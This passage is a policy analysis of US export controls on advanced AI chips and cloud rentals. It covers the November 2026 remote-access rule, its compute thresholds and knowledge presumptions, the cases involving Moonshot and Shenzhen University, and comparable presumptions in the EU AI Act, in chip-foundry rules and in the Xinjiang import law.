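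Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). It later denied that distillation had improved Kimi K3, but the denial did not address the servers. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless. Neither the AFP report nor Hamit's contains a reply from a Thai operator or the Thai government, and an operator whom Kratsios had not named would have had little reason to volunteer one. Some specialists doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities because the two were released so close together, but their doubts do not affect the claims about hardware.

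In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that seemed to support the claim that Moonshot had obtained banned servers. Filings with Beijing regulators described a contract, signed in August, for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They listed the servers as located in China and worth $64.8 million. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and the filings no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg contacted the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*. Someone could have removed the name either to correct an error or to hide the customer. The signed contract, or a record of who requested the change, would be more informative.

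This contract also shows how rental and diversion could occur together. Moonshot would have been only a tenant, but if the servers were in China without a licence, someone had exported them illegally. The exporter would be liable regardless, while the tenant's legal position would depend on what it knew and on the terms of the rules.

Even if the filings are accurate, these servers did not train Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced that model in July, a month before the date of the contract. There would also have been too few of them for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would contain 256 chips. Running at a peak speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, those chips would take about five years to complete the run.

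### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

The Shenzhen University case is much smaller, but it has the clearest documentary evidence of who the customer was. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases, which showed that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them had named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider. According to a document from March 2024, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through Yunda Technology, a Chinese intermediary.

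Like Orlan behind the reseller Pell, the university was a hidden customer, but it identified itself because Chinese public bodies publish what they buy. A private company would have had no duty to publish its purchases, so searching purchase records is of little use against a developer like Orlan.

Tender documents can also mislead investigators, because a planned purchase may never happen. Reuters found that Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with its own language model, had planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's cloud, but the institute said it never went through with the purchase. The Shenzhen University document recorded spending, which is better evidence of use, but only Amazon's logs could show how many hours of which chips the university had used.

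The document did not specify the project either, but the $28,000 price was too low for a very large one. Even at $1 per chip-hour, far below Amazon's prices at the time, it would have bought 28,000 chip-hours. An H100 running at its full 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for that long would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The money could have paid for a small training run, some fine-tuning or a term of student exercises.

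Amazon said that it complied with all applicable laws, and neither the university nor Yunda responded to Reuters. Based on the tender, Amazon was probably right, because the 2024 export rules covered the transfer of goods, software and technology, and the university had received none of Nvidia's chips. Nobody diverted anything, so even a complete set of Amazon's logs would not have shown a diversion.

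## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the US government began to require licences for some rentals that it had previously seemed to allow. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

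Section 744.24 controls rental through the chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips or servers, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing. There are no licence exceptions, and officials decide applications case by case. To prove a breach, the authority has to show four things:

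1. The chips were going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre was providing, or was going to provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP).
3. The access was "to or for" a company from a restricted country.
4. The supplier knew this.

Nothing on the list concerns training, because the bureau wants to stop these companies from running advanced models as well as training them. The authority therefore does not have to prove the workload link. The drawback is that the rule also covers a Chinese company that rents the chips to design drugs or forecast the weather.

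As the National Law Review points out, the rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section.

### Headquarters, parents and intermediaries

The rule covers any company headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The National Law Review calls both kinds "covered companies".

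The ownership test is narrower than lawyers' summaries can suggest. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes a duty to scrutinise customers with any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. The wording about "any" ownership comes from a note on what suppliers should find out, and it does not define who is covered. The paper also refers to service to companies "located" in those countries, but location is not the test. A French bank's office in Shanghai, for example, is in China, while the bank's headquarters are in Paris.

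If a Singaporean software company has one investor in Shanghai who holds 3 per cent of its shares, a supplier has to find out about the investor, but the company is not covered. According to the National Law Review, the bureau asks the wider question to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. For example, a Chinese developer could move its registered headquarters to Singapore while its founders stay in Beijing and keep control. Because the founders are individuals rather than a parent company, the developer would no longer be covered on paper. The supplier would learn about the founders by asking who controls the developer, but would still have to decide whether the real headquarters had ever left Beijing.

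The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the account holder. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule reaches customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If Orlan, the developer in the hypothetical case, hired a Singaporean firm to train a model, the computing would be for Orlan even if the firm used its own engineers and account and Orlan never logged in. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the firm trains a model on its own initiative and sells it to Orlan a year later, or if it serves a finished chatbot to hundreds of companies, a few of them Chinese.

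If Orlan has its headquarters in a restricted country, the authority would not need proof under this test that the computing on Account 1 was for Orlan. Orlan is the subsidiary's parent, so the subsidiary is covered even if its staff were running their own research project. The authority would still need that proof for Accounts 2 and 3.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips and FLOP

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. "Aggregate" TPP is the sum across all the chips.

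12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 758 H100s just exceed the threshold, and 95 eight-chip servers hold 760. The National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

To compare this with limits on the size of a training run, the chips have to run for some period. For 760 H100s over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

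760 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is about 2 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. At the same rate, the 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore applies to many companies that could not train a frontier model in a useful time. The three accounts in the Orlan example are about 16, 13 and 11 times the threshold.

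The new threshold is much lower than the bureau's earlier ones. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but the bureau never enforced, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 the bureau's guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres of more than 10 megawatts. The 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt at their rated maximum, not counting cooling and other equipment.

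TPP is an imperfect measure of training capacity. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the regulations use the one that gives the highest TPP. A B300 has 1.5 times the TPP of a B200, but both peak at roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, because the B300's gains are in less precise formats. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 334 B200s could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations, while 223 B300s, with about the same total TPP, could perform only about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the legal threshold with less usable computing capacity if it rents newer chips.

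As worded, the test also doesn't account for how long a company has access to the chips. A company with access to 758 H100s for an afternoon has the same aggregate TPP as one with access for a year. The 32 servers in the disputed filings about Moonshot would total about 13.8 million TPP. If they had been in Malaysia, they would have exceeded the threshold, but at 40 per cent utilisation they would have needed about 12 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

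It is also unclear whose access to count. The bureau's preamble refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies", and the law firms' summaries vary in the same way. Suppose that ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one data centre. Together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, but each has less than 1.6 million. A cautious operator would probably add them up, treating ten small customers as one large one when the only evidence connecting them is the country they come from.

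### Adding up linked data centres

To stop customers from staying below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of several buildings, the rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. For example, if a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, the total of 12.7 million TPP exceeds the threshold if the two sites are linked. Otherwise, each site counts separately.

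This test is easier to apply than the algorithm Seferis and Fist propose, which adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchanged enough data. An investigator can look at how the operator built its network and does not need records of traffic between particular jobs. But the test can add up two unrelated jobs just because the operator could have moved either one to the other site.

The rule can also miss a single job split across several operators. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten operators whose data centres have no connection. Each operator provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Slow communication between sites would make it difficult to train one model on all of them, though newer training methods are reducing that obstacle. If the developer connected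 the sites with its own software, a lawyer could argue that this linked them. But the ten operators might not know about one another, and their suppliers could then hardly have knowledge of the link.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. An operator might do this to count its Chinese customers' chips accurately and stay below the threshold, or to split one large customer's chips into several small totals. An inspector who saw only the network diagram could not tell which motive the operator had.

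### Who has to ask whom

Because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Under the rule, the bureau expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to be able to hand it over. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* adds a duty to notify the buyer. The resulting chain of questions looks like this:

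| Who | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Supplier of chips or servers | Ask the data centre for records of its customer checks, including whether persons in restricted countries own or control any customer |
| Supplier of chips or servers | Tell the data centre that a later change to a restricted use will require a licence, and that it must follow the bureau's KYC guidance |
| Data centre | Ask its customers who owns and controls them |
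| Reseller or other intermediary | Give the data centre enough information about its clients to show whom the computing is for |

The last row follows from the rule's coverage of indirect access, but the chain is weakest there. The question about ownership would not reveal that Orlan is behind Account 2. Nobody in a restricted country owns Pell, so Pell could answer truthfully, and the supplier would receive a clean record of checks on a data centre that was providing Orlan with 160 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore suggests that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing. It warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

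Each company in the chain also has something to lose by answering. Pell's client list is its main commercial asset, and a data centre that asks for it may sell the same service. An independent auditor could confirm to the data centre that none of Pell's clients is a covered company, without naming them. The data centre would have to trust the auditor, but it would have better evidence than Pell's word.

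Without waiting for any of these answers, the bureau can tell a company that particular items present an unacceptable risk of restricted use. The company then needs a licence to ship them, and what it knew becomes largely irrelevant.

### When a data centre cannot or will not answer

Under a note to section 744.24, if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to verify compliance, the supplier has a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The presumption disappears if the supplier resolves the red flag before proceeding. Otherwise the supplier needs a licence, and if it ships without one, it is in the same legal position as a company that had been told the chips were for Orlan.

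This is a rebuttable presumption about the supplier's state of mind. It does not establish that the data centre serves Chinese companies, or put the data centre or its customers on a list. The authority has to prove only that the information was missing. The supplier must then provide the evidence to resolve the doubt, although it usually knows less about the customers than anyone else in the chain.

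A Dutch data centre might refuse for an innocent reason, such as having promised its clients confidentiality or never having asked them who their shareholders are. The note treats such a refusal the same as one by an operator with something to hide. The supplier could still resolve the red flag with evidence that does not depend on names. For example, if the data centre and any sites linked to it will have only 600 H100s after the delivery, it cannot give anybody access to more than 9.5 million TPP. Its capacity alone would clear it, just as an upper bound on computing could clear the software company behind Account 3 of exceeding a limit on size.

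The supplier must resolve the red flag before it ships. If it ships without doing so, and an investigation later finds that all the data centre's customers were Dutch, the supplier could reasonably argue that it can't have known about a restricted use that never existed. The bureau could reply that the note allows a supplier to resolve the red flag only before shipping, and no court has yet had to decide between these arguments.

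This presumption does not arise if the data centre supplies a complete and plausible set of forged customer records, because it has not declined to answer. The authority would then have to prove the supplier's knowledge by other means, such as an email from a salesman who had visited the site. An honest operator that admits it cannot identify some customers therefore causes its supplier more legal trouble than a dishonest one that forges the records well.

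### Changes of use and existing customers

The licence requirement continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts to give covered companies access above the threshold, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content also does not apply, so chips built into a server abroad remain controlled.

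A change of use can happen without any decision by the data centre. If Orlan bought the software company behind Account 3, the account's 8,000 chips would begin to serve a covered company on the day the purchase closed, though the staff, code and login credentials might stay the same. A data centre that checked owners only when the customer signed up would not know about the change, and its supplier would be even less likely to know. An operator that wants to comply could require customers by contract to report a new owner before the sale closes.

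The bureau allowed 90 days for data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so even a data centre that applies promptly depends on officials to decide in time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that the transition leaves important questions about which arrangements qualify. One plausible borderline case is a contract signed in October 2026 for chips that the operator switches on in December, because the data centre agreed to provide the computing before the rule but did not start until afterwards.

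The bureau can put pressure on an operator that has no assets in the United States by threatening future restrictions. The operator may already have all the chips it needs for its present customers, but it will want spare parts and the next generation of hardware. The threat is much weaker against an operator that plans to close in two years.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describes these as systems used primarily to filter and suggest products, services or content, based on data such as a user's past purchases, search history and demographics. Anyone who relies on the exclusion must report this to the bureau.

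Because of the exclusion, a case must again establish the workload link, since the same chips can run a video recommender during the day and train a language model at night. Workload classification is of limited help because a recommender system is trained and then run, like a language model. Companies also increasingly build both from the same kinds of network, so chip readings that resemble those of a language model would not disprove a claim that the chips were running a recommender system.

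Better evidence would come from the customer, who could show that the system's output went to a shop or a video service and that the amount of computing made sense for the number of users. A company with 20 million shoppers and enough chips to serve a billion would need to explain the excess. The word "primarily" creates some doubt about a system that recommends products through a general-purpose chatbot, because it may use most of its computing for conversation.

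### Licences for every shipment to five countries

The bureau now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips, because it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

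This makes attribution unnecessary for proving a breach. If a server reaches Malaysia without a licence, and neither the exemption nor the grace period for shipments in transit applies, the authority does not have to find out whether Orlan, Pell or a Malaysian bank used it. The exporter has to satisfy officials about the user earlier, when it applies for the licence. A requirement of this kind would have been far easier to enforce against Megaspeed's suppliers than a ban on buying chips for a Chinese company. It also burdens the Malaysian bank, which has to wait for permission because of what other companies in the country may have done.

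The bureau also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and export prohibitions for the foreign persons involved.

### Whether the bureau already controlled such rentals

In January 2009 the bureau published an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also considered that a program had not been exported if a foreign customer used it on an American server but could not download it.

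The argument that rentals were illegal starts with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), it required a licence worldwide for controlled chips "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The bureau now claims that a chip exported to Malaysia to provide computing for a Chinese company was "for" that company. According to the National Law Review, the bureau also reads an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), as covering data centres whose main user is a covered company, with main use depending on a 50 per cent test. That may explain why Nvidia reportedly told data-centre clients to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of capacity, although the limit could also have been a commercial precaution.

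The bureau's reading is plausible for a data centre built and filled with chips for a single Chinese tenant. It is much less plausible for one that rented spare capacity to dozens of customers, because its chips were no more "for" the Chinese customers than for the others.

The bureau's later conduct also counts against the view that every large rental to a Chinese company already required a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider to train models for a Chinese company was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If all large rentals had already required a licence, the bureau would have had little reason to warn only about the dangerous ones. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access.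 *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when the new rule appeared in November.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers from the bureau's support that the bureau thought it needed the new power. That is reasonable, though agencies sometimes support a bill to remove doubt about a power they already claim. WilmerHale also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which the firm reads as a sign of a split within the government.

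The bureau calls the new section a "logical extension of existing controls". That description fits new exports fairly well, because the bureau has long required a licence when an exporter knows that goods are going to a forbidden use. Its authority over chips already installed abroad is more doubtful. US regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so the bureau can argue that a data centre makes a transfer when it begins to serve Orlan. A challenger would reply that the data centre still owns and operates the chips, and that only the buyer of a service has changed. WilmerHale concludes that the bureau appears to claim wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 than it did before. In Wiley's view, the rule narrows the 2009 position without overturning it.

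The bureau's claims about past rentals are its weakest, and Morrison Foerster calls them "contestable". A criminal conviction would require proof that a company broke the law wilfully, and a defendant could show the jury the bureau's own published advice. Civil penalties do not generally require wilfulness, so the claims may still help the bureau negotiate settlements.

The bureau's reading of the earlier rules also makes the 90-day transition risky. A Malaysian data centre that applies for a licence has to tell the bureau which covered companies it serves and with how many chips. If the bureau is right about the earlier rules, the data centre would be admitting to violations that may go back to 2023. If it does not apply, it may lose access to new chips. The bureau could remove this dilemma by promising not to use applications to punish past rentals, and it would probably get better information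 about who has been renting what.

### The parent test and the Affiliates Rule

The bureau has another ownership rule, which is based on named companies instead of countries. *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (Tewarie, 2025) explains that before September 2025, restrictions on a company on the Entity List also covered branches that were not legally distinct from it, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, counting their shares together.

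| Company | Parent test in section 744.24 | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean subsidiary that belongs entirely to an unlisted Chinese developer | Covered | Not covered |
| Malaysian company that belongs 30 and 25 per cent to two listed Chinese companies and 45 per cent to its Malaysian founder | Unclear, because it may have no parent | Covered |
| Singaporean company whose controlling founders live in Beijing, with no listed owners | Not covered, unless its real headquarters is in Beijing | Not covered |

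An investigator can apply the Affiliates Rule by multiplying and adding percentages from share registers. The parent test has no percentage, so it can require a judgement about which company is at the top and where its managers work. The parent test is still more useful for attributing rented chips, because it covers developers that the government has never named. Both tests give the wrong answer if a nominee holds the shares and the supplier believes the nominee is the real owner.

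The Affiliates Rule extends a listing only to companies that the listed company owns. The listing of Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, would therefore not extend to Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. For rented chips, only the parent test applies to those companies.

Tewarie also describes a red flag that applies when an exporter cannot determine who owns a customer. The exporter must resolve the question or apply for a licence. A supplier has much the same choice under section 744.24 when a data centre does not answer.

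After trade negotiations with China, the bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025. The suspension ran until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Unless the bureau extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since then, and exporters have had to use both tests since section 744.24 took effect on 19 November.

### How suppliers may treat lawful customers

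The rule's early effects are mostly legal work. Katten tells companies that own, operate, finance or supply data centres abroad to check whether their customers are owned or controlled from the restricted countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that these companies should estimate the revenue they could lose if a service has to stop. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026) advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

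It is too early to measure how many lawful customers suppliers have refused, but the rule gives them a strong reason to refuse some. Suppose that a supplier would make a profit of $5 million by selling 800 H100s to a data centre, and would lose $100 million in penalties and future business if the sale turned out to break the rule. If *p* is the probability of a breach, the supplier expects to lose money by selling when:

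*p* × $100 million > (1 − *p*) × $5 million

This is true whenever *p* is above about 4.8 per cent. A supplier that follows this calculation turns away data centres that are 95 per cent likely to be lawful. No court would find a company liable on a 5 per cent probability, but the supplier is deciding whether to take a risk on the data centre's behalf, not whether the data centre is guilty.

Suppliers would probably refuse small operators more often than large ones. A large operator can afford a compliance department and an outside auditor, and a supplier will not want to lose its business. A small operator may be unable to answer a 40-page questionnaire about its clients' shareholders. Suppliers may also treat the wider question about "any" ownership as the legal test, because refusing anyone who has a Chinese shareholder is cheaper than finding out who the ultimate parent is. The Singaporean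 company with the 3 per cent investor would then lose its supply of chips even though the rule does not cover it.

A company in that position has little to appeal against, because the government has made no decision about it. The company can offer more documents or try another supplier, which will have the same incentives. The supplier could apply for a licence instead of refusing. Officials would then decide, and they may know more about the company than the supplier does, but a company that needs its chips in January may not be able to wait.

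## Legal presumptions already in use

When a data centre won't identify its customers, section 744.24 presumes only that the supplier knew of a restricted use. Other laws make presumptions about the product itself. The European Union presumes that an AI model is highly capable if its training used enough computing. The United States presumes that certain chips are restricted AI chips, and that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang are the product of forced labour. Under these laws, the authority doesn't have to prove something that is hard to observe, but the laws differ in how easily an innocent company can rebut the presumption and in what happens to its business in the meantime.

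### The EU presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are difficult to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the Act's threshold in about 290 days.

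The model's "provider" is responsible, which under the Act means the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The term does not refer to a compute provider. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification can arrive months before there is a model to test.

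When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Useful evidence would include test results showing that the model is far weaker than the leading ones. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", which the Act does not equate with any of the usual standards of proof, such as the balance of probabilities. The burden of persuasion is clearly on the developer, though, because the Commission must reject the arguments unless they demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk, so merely raising a doubt is not enough.

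The best candidate for an exception is probably a model whose training was wasteful. The number of candidates may grow each year, since a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023 was among the most advanced, while one trained with the same amount today may be well behind. The Commission can raise the threshold to keep up. It can also designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold on other grounds, including its number of users, which subjects the model to the extra duties.

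The developer can go on training and selling the model while the Commission considers its arguments, but under the guidelines it should carry out the extra duties unless the Commission accepts those arguments. It has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the presumption is wrong, the developer therefore loses money and staff time but can keep its product on the market. If the developer ignores the duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

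### Which computing counts, and whose it is

The guidelines count more than the main training run. The total also includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers can estimate it from the hardware, using the formula of chips, speed, time and utilisation, or from the design of the model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

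Developers divide training text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a developer could honestly believe that the presumption did not apply when it did.

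An investigator with a compute provider's records can use the hardware formula, while the design formula requires facts that usually only the developer has. Comparing the two results is a useful check. If Orlan declared a total of 0.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> based on its model's design, and the records of Accounts 1 and 2 gave 0.76 × 10<sup>26</sup>, Orlan would have to explain the difference. The cause might be innocent, such as abandoned experiments.

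A model's provider is responsible for it, whatever name is on the cloud account. If a contractor trains a model that Orlan sells as its own, Orlan is the provider. When several companies build a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. They also treat later work on a model, by the provider or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Once somebody had shown that Accounts 1 and 2 both contributed to the model, their computing would therefore count towards Orlan's total, even though a subsidiary and a reseller signed the contracts.

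A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing that the original took. Orlan's released model took 0.76 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold for modifying it is about 0.25 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the software company behind Account 3 later used 0.28 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to modify the model, it would become responsible for the modified version. Two companies could stay below the threshold through compute structuring, with each doing half of that work, unless the Commission could show that they were acting together.

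This process works smoothly when the developer notifies the Commission. If the developer doesn't, the Commission has to establish the amount of computing itself, by demanding documents or examining the model. Each of the three accounts in the Orlan example used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but not necessarily to train a model. The presumption allows the Commission to infer a model's capability from the computing used to train it, but the investigator still has to show that an account's computing was used to train the model.

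### The US presumption about advanced chips

Many chip designers own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes pieces of silicon called dies, and another company may then assemble one or more dies into the finished chip. US export rules restrict chips above certain performance levels, but a foundry may not know how its customer's chip will perform. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing the design file, and that performance can be hard to judge even from the file.

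The bureau had earlier told foundries to treat a chip as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and a fast type of memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die just under the red-flag figure and pay a packaging company to build it into a more powerful product. Each supplier would then see only a piece that looked harmless, as happens when a developer divides a training run among accounts.

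The January 2025 rule bases its presumption on the manufacturing process, which the foundry can check at once. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the presumption applies to logic chips, which process data, if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. According to ArentFox Schiff, the law presumes that such a chip belongs in the restricted export category and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship the chip has to rebut the presumption, and the 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so.

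| Route | What overcomes the presumption | Since November 2026, for designers in the affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| a | The designer has approved or authorised status | Still available |
| b | The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to its characteristics | Closed |
| c | An approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has too few transistors | Closed |

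The transistor limit is normally 30 billion, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Nobody has to weigh evidence about what the chip is for, so a company with a small chip can get a quick and predictable answer. However, the limit is somewhat inaccurate for large chips. A designer of a big processor for cars might be well within the performance limit, but would still need trusted status or a licence if its chip had 35 billion transistors.

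### Trusted designers

The government checks approved designers before any order. The first list contained 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. A committee from several US agencies considers, among other things, each company's record on export controls, any doubts about its ownership, and its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources. Start-ups will find it harder to join such a list because they lack a long record.

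An authorised designer has a lighter, temporary status. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that the United States treats as low-risk, must not have a parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and must agree to give the foundry information for its quarterly reports to the bureau. The reports identify the designer, its products and the quantity sold. They also include a form with questions such as whether a party appears to be overpaying, and an unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

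Authorised status was due to become harder to keep in April 2026, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline for seeking approved status to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant may count as authorised for only 180 days.

Until one of the routes is available, the foundry needs a licence to ship. The legal duty to answer is the foundry's, but the designer has to wait too and may need the foundry's cooperation to clear its own chip. The 2025 rule did include one sensible protection for designers. An unsuccessful application for approved status creates no new licence requirement and does not prevent a later application, so a designer can apply without worsening its legal position. A data centre that applies for a licence under section 744.24 has no such assurance.

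### The narrowing of November 2026

The bureau closed routes b and c to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The National Law Review notes that either the designer's location or its ultimate parent's headquarters can trigger the restriction, so foundries have to check both. According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese-funded companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia to order chips that are each below the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

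That worry is reasonable, since BIS reported persistent attempts in 2025 to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. But the change also takes good evidence away from honest designers. Suppose a Singaporean start-up designs a camera chip with five billion transistors. Previously, a foundry could have packaged the chip and attested to its characteristics. Now the start-up needs approved status, even if everyone agrees on the transistor count. The 2025 rule describes applicants as designers planning to make restricted chips, which is awkward for a company arguing that its chip is not restricted.

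The 2025 criteria exclude designers headquartered in China from both approved and authorised status, so once the other routes are closed, these designers have no way to rebut the presumption. At least for these companies, the presumption has become a rule about the designer's nationality. Their foundries can still apply for a licence, but the law would still treat the chip as restricted.

Holland & Knight note that designers in Israel cannot obtain authorised status either. The November rule also requires a licence for restricted chips going to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the firm expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approved status. Some of the burden will fall on companies that nobody suspects. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list are Korean, 이 reports, and smaller designers without approved status had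 been the main users of the routes the bureau has narrowed.

### The US presumption about Xinjiang

US law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officials found it difficult to prove how a factory in Xinjiang treated its workers. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2021, requires customs officials to presume that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The presumption took effect in June 2022.

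The law presumes that forced labour was involved, and bans the import, if any part of the goods was mined, produced or manufactured in Xinjiang, or was produced anywhere by a company on a special government list. There is no minimum share, so a few grams of Xinjiang cotton in a shirt sewn in Vietnam are enough to trigger the presumption. The list, which is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List, had 144 companies by January 2025.

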